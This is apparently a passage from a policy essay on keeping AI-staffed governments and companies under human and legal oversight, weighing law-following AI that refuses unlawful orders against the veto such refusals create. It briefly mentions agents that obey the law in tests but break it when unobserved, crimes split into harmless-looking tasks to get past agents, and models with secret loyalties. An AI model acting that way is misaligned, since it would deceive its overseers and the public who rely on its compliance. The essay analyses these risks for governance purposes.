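People outside an organization could also influence its AI systems before they make any decisions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes bringing collective decision-making into the development and deployment of AI, and uses social choice theory to judge the methods. Patients and nurses, for example, might vote on how a hospital's scheduling system should weigh short waits against fair access. This would address part of the agenda problem, since the AI would search for options using aims that more people had chosen. The hospital's directors could still give the system different instructions later, unless changing the aims also required a vote.

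Outside overseers also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025, President Donald Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Inspectors would matter even more in an agency with few human staff, because fewer employees could report wrongdoing.

Published records could partly replace those employees. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that decisions made with AI are democratically legitimate only if they remain under identifiable human authority and are transparent enough for people to contest. A company or agency could log every instruction its officers give to AI systems and store the log where the officers cannot alter it. This would usually give investigators better evidence than a whistleblower's memory. But records do little against a coup that is over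 before anyone reads them. Military orders also have to stay secret for a time, so a copy of each order could go immediately to a court or a legislative committee.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The AI staff might also provide a check. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny. They worry about replacing it with "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when breaking it would harm the people they work for. They want the law to require agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, to refuse when their superiors order them to break the law. The agents would have legal duties without needing to be legal persons or have any rights.

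In one of their examples, a state prison warden wants to punish a prisoner for being disrespectful, and forges a note from the prison doctor to stop the prisoner's medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. A human warden could face a federal lawsuit, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did this, the prisoner could not sue it because it is not a person. The state itself is immune, and the medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue. It would be much better to have an AI warden that refused to forge the note.

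O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules against harming others. They do not expect perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk. They also consider banning AI agents from government altogether. They don't rule this out, but they point out that a ban would deny the public useful services, put the country behind its rivals, and perhaps leave regulators without the AI they need to supervise other AI.

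Punishing violations afterwards would be a weak remedy in government, because officials and agencies are often immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar anyone from deploying an agent in some high-stakes settings without proof that it follows the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) also want an agent's compliance verified before it receives any government power.

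Such proof is hard to provide. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that existing training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will obey any set of rules, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints on their proposal. An agent might obey the law in tests and break it when it thinks nobody is checking. A dishonest official could also split a crime into harmless-looking tasks and give each one to a different agent, so that none of them had enough information to refuse. Human staff can be deceived in the same way, but they talk to one another and sometimes work out what is going on.

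### Does this give AI a veto?

An AI agent that can refuse unlawful orders has a veto over some human decisions. In RAND's terms, it becomes a member of every coalition that can carry out those decisions. Such a veto seems to defeat the purpose of reserving them for humans.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger. A government that buys an AI model also gets the rules its developer built into it, so some authority over right and wrong moves from elected officials to a company. The Pentagon raised much the same objection when Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of Claude.

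O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a developer's own values. Elected legislatures make the law, and courts have settled ways to resolve disputes about what it means. There is no similar procedure for disputes about a company's ethics. The veto is also narrow, since an agent can refuse an order but cannot give a different one. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse obviously criminal orders, and few people think this duty puts them in command.

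This is a good reply for clear cases, such as an order to murder a political rival. In unclear cases, the AI has to interpret the law before any court does, and the same interpretation may apply in every office that uses the model. A judge or an independent official should therefore be able to overrule a refusal quickly. The person who gave the order should not have that power, or the refusal would only delay a determined wrongdoer.

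Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend buying AI from a wider range of suppliers and keeping records of decisions. With several suppliers, no single developer's rules apply everywhere, and a secret loyalty in one model does less damage. But a leader whose order is refused can also try other suppliers' models until one obeys. To guard against this, the duty to refuse would have to apply to every model the government uses, and each refusal should go into a record that outsiders can see.

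Law-following AI also offers little protection against leaders who change the law first. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. An AI civil service trained to obey the law might have carried out the decrees that followed. Many harmful orders in companies are also legal, and human employees sometimes refuse them, or resign and tell a newspaper.

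A government that wants to keep this kind of resistance could require organizations to keep some people in the jobs that an abuse of power would depend on, such as releasing large payments, guarding weapons or changing an AI system's instructions. These people would need protection from dismissal and someone outside the organization to report to. If an unlawful order needed the help of fourteen such people, and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be just over half.
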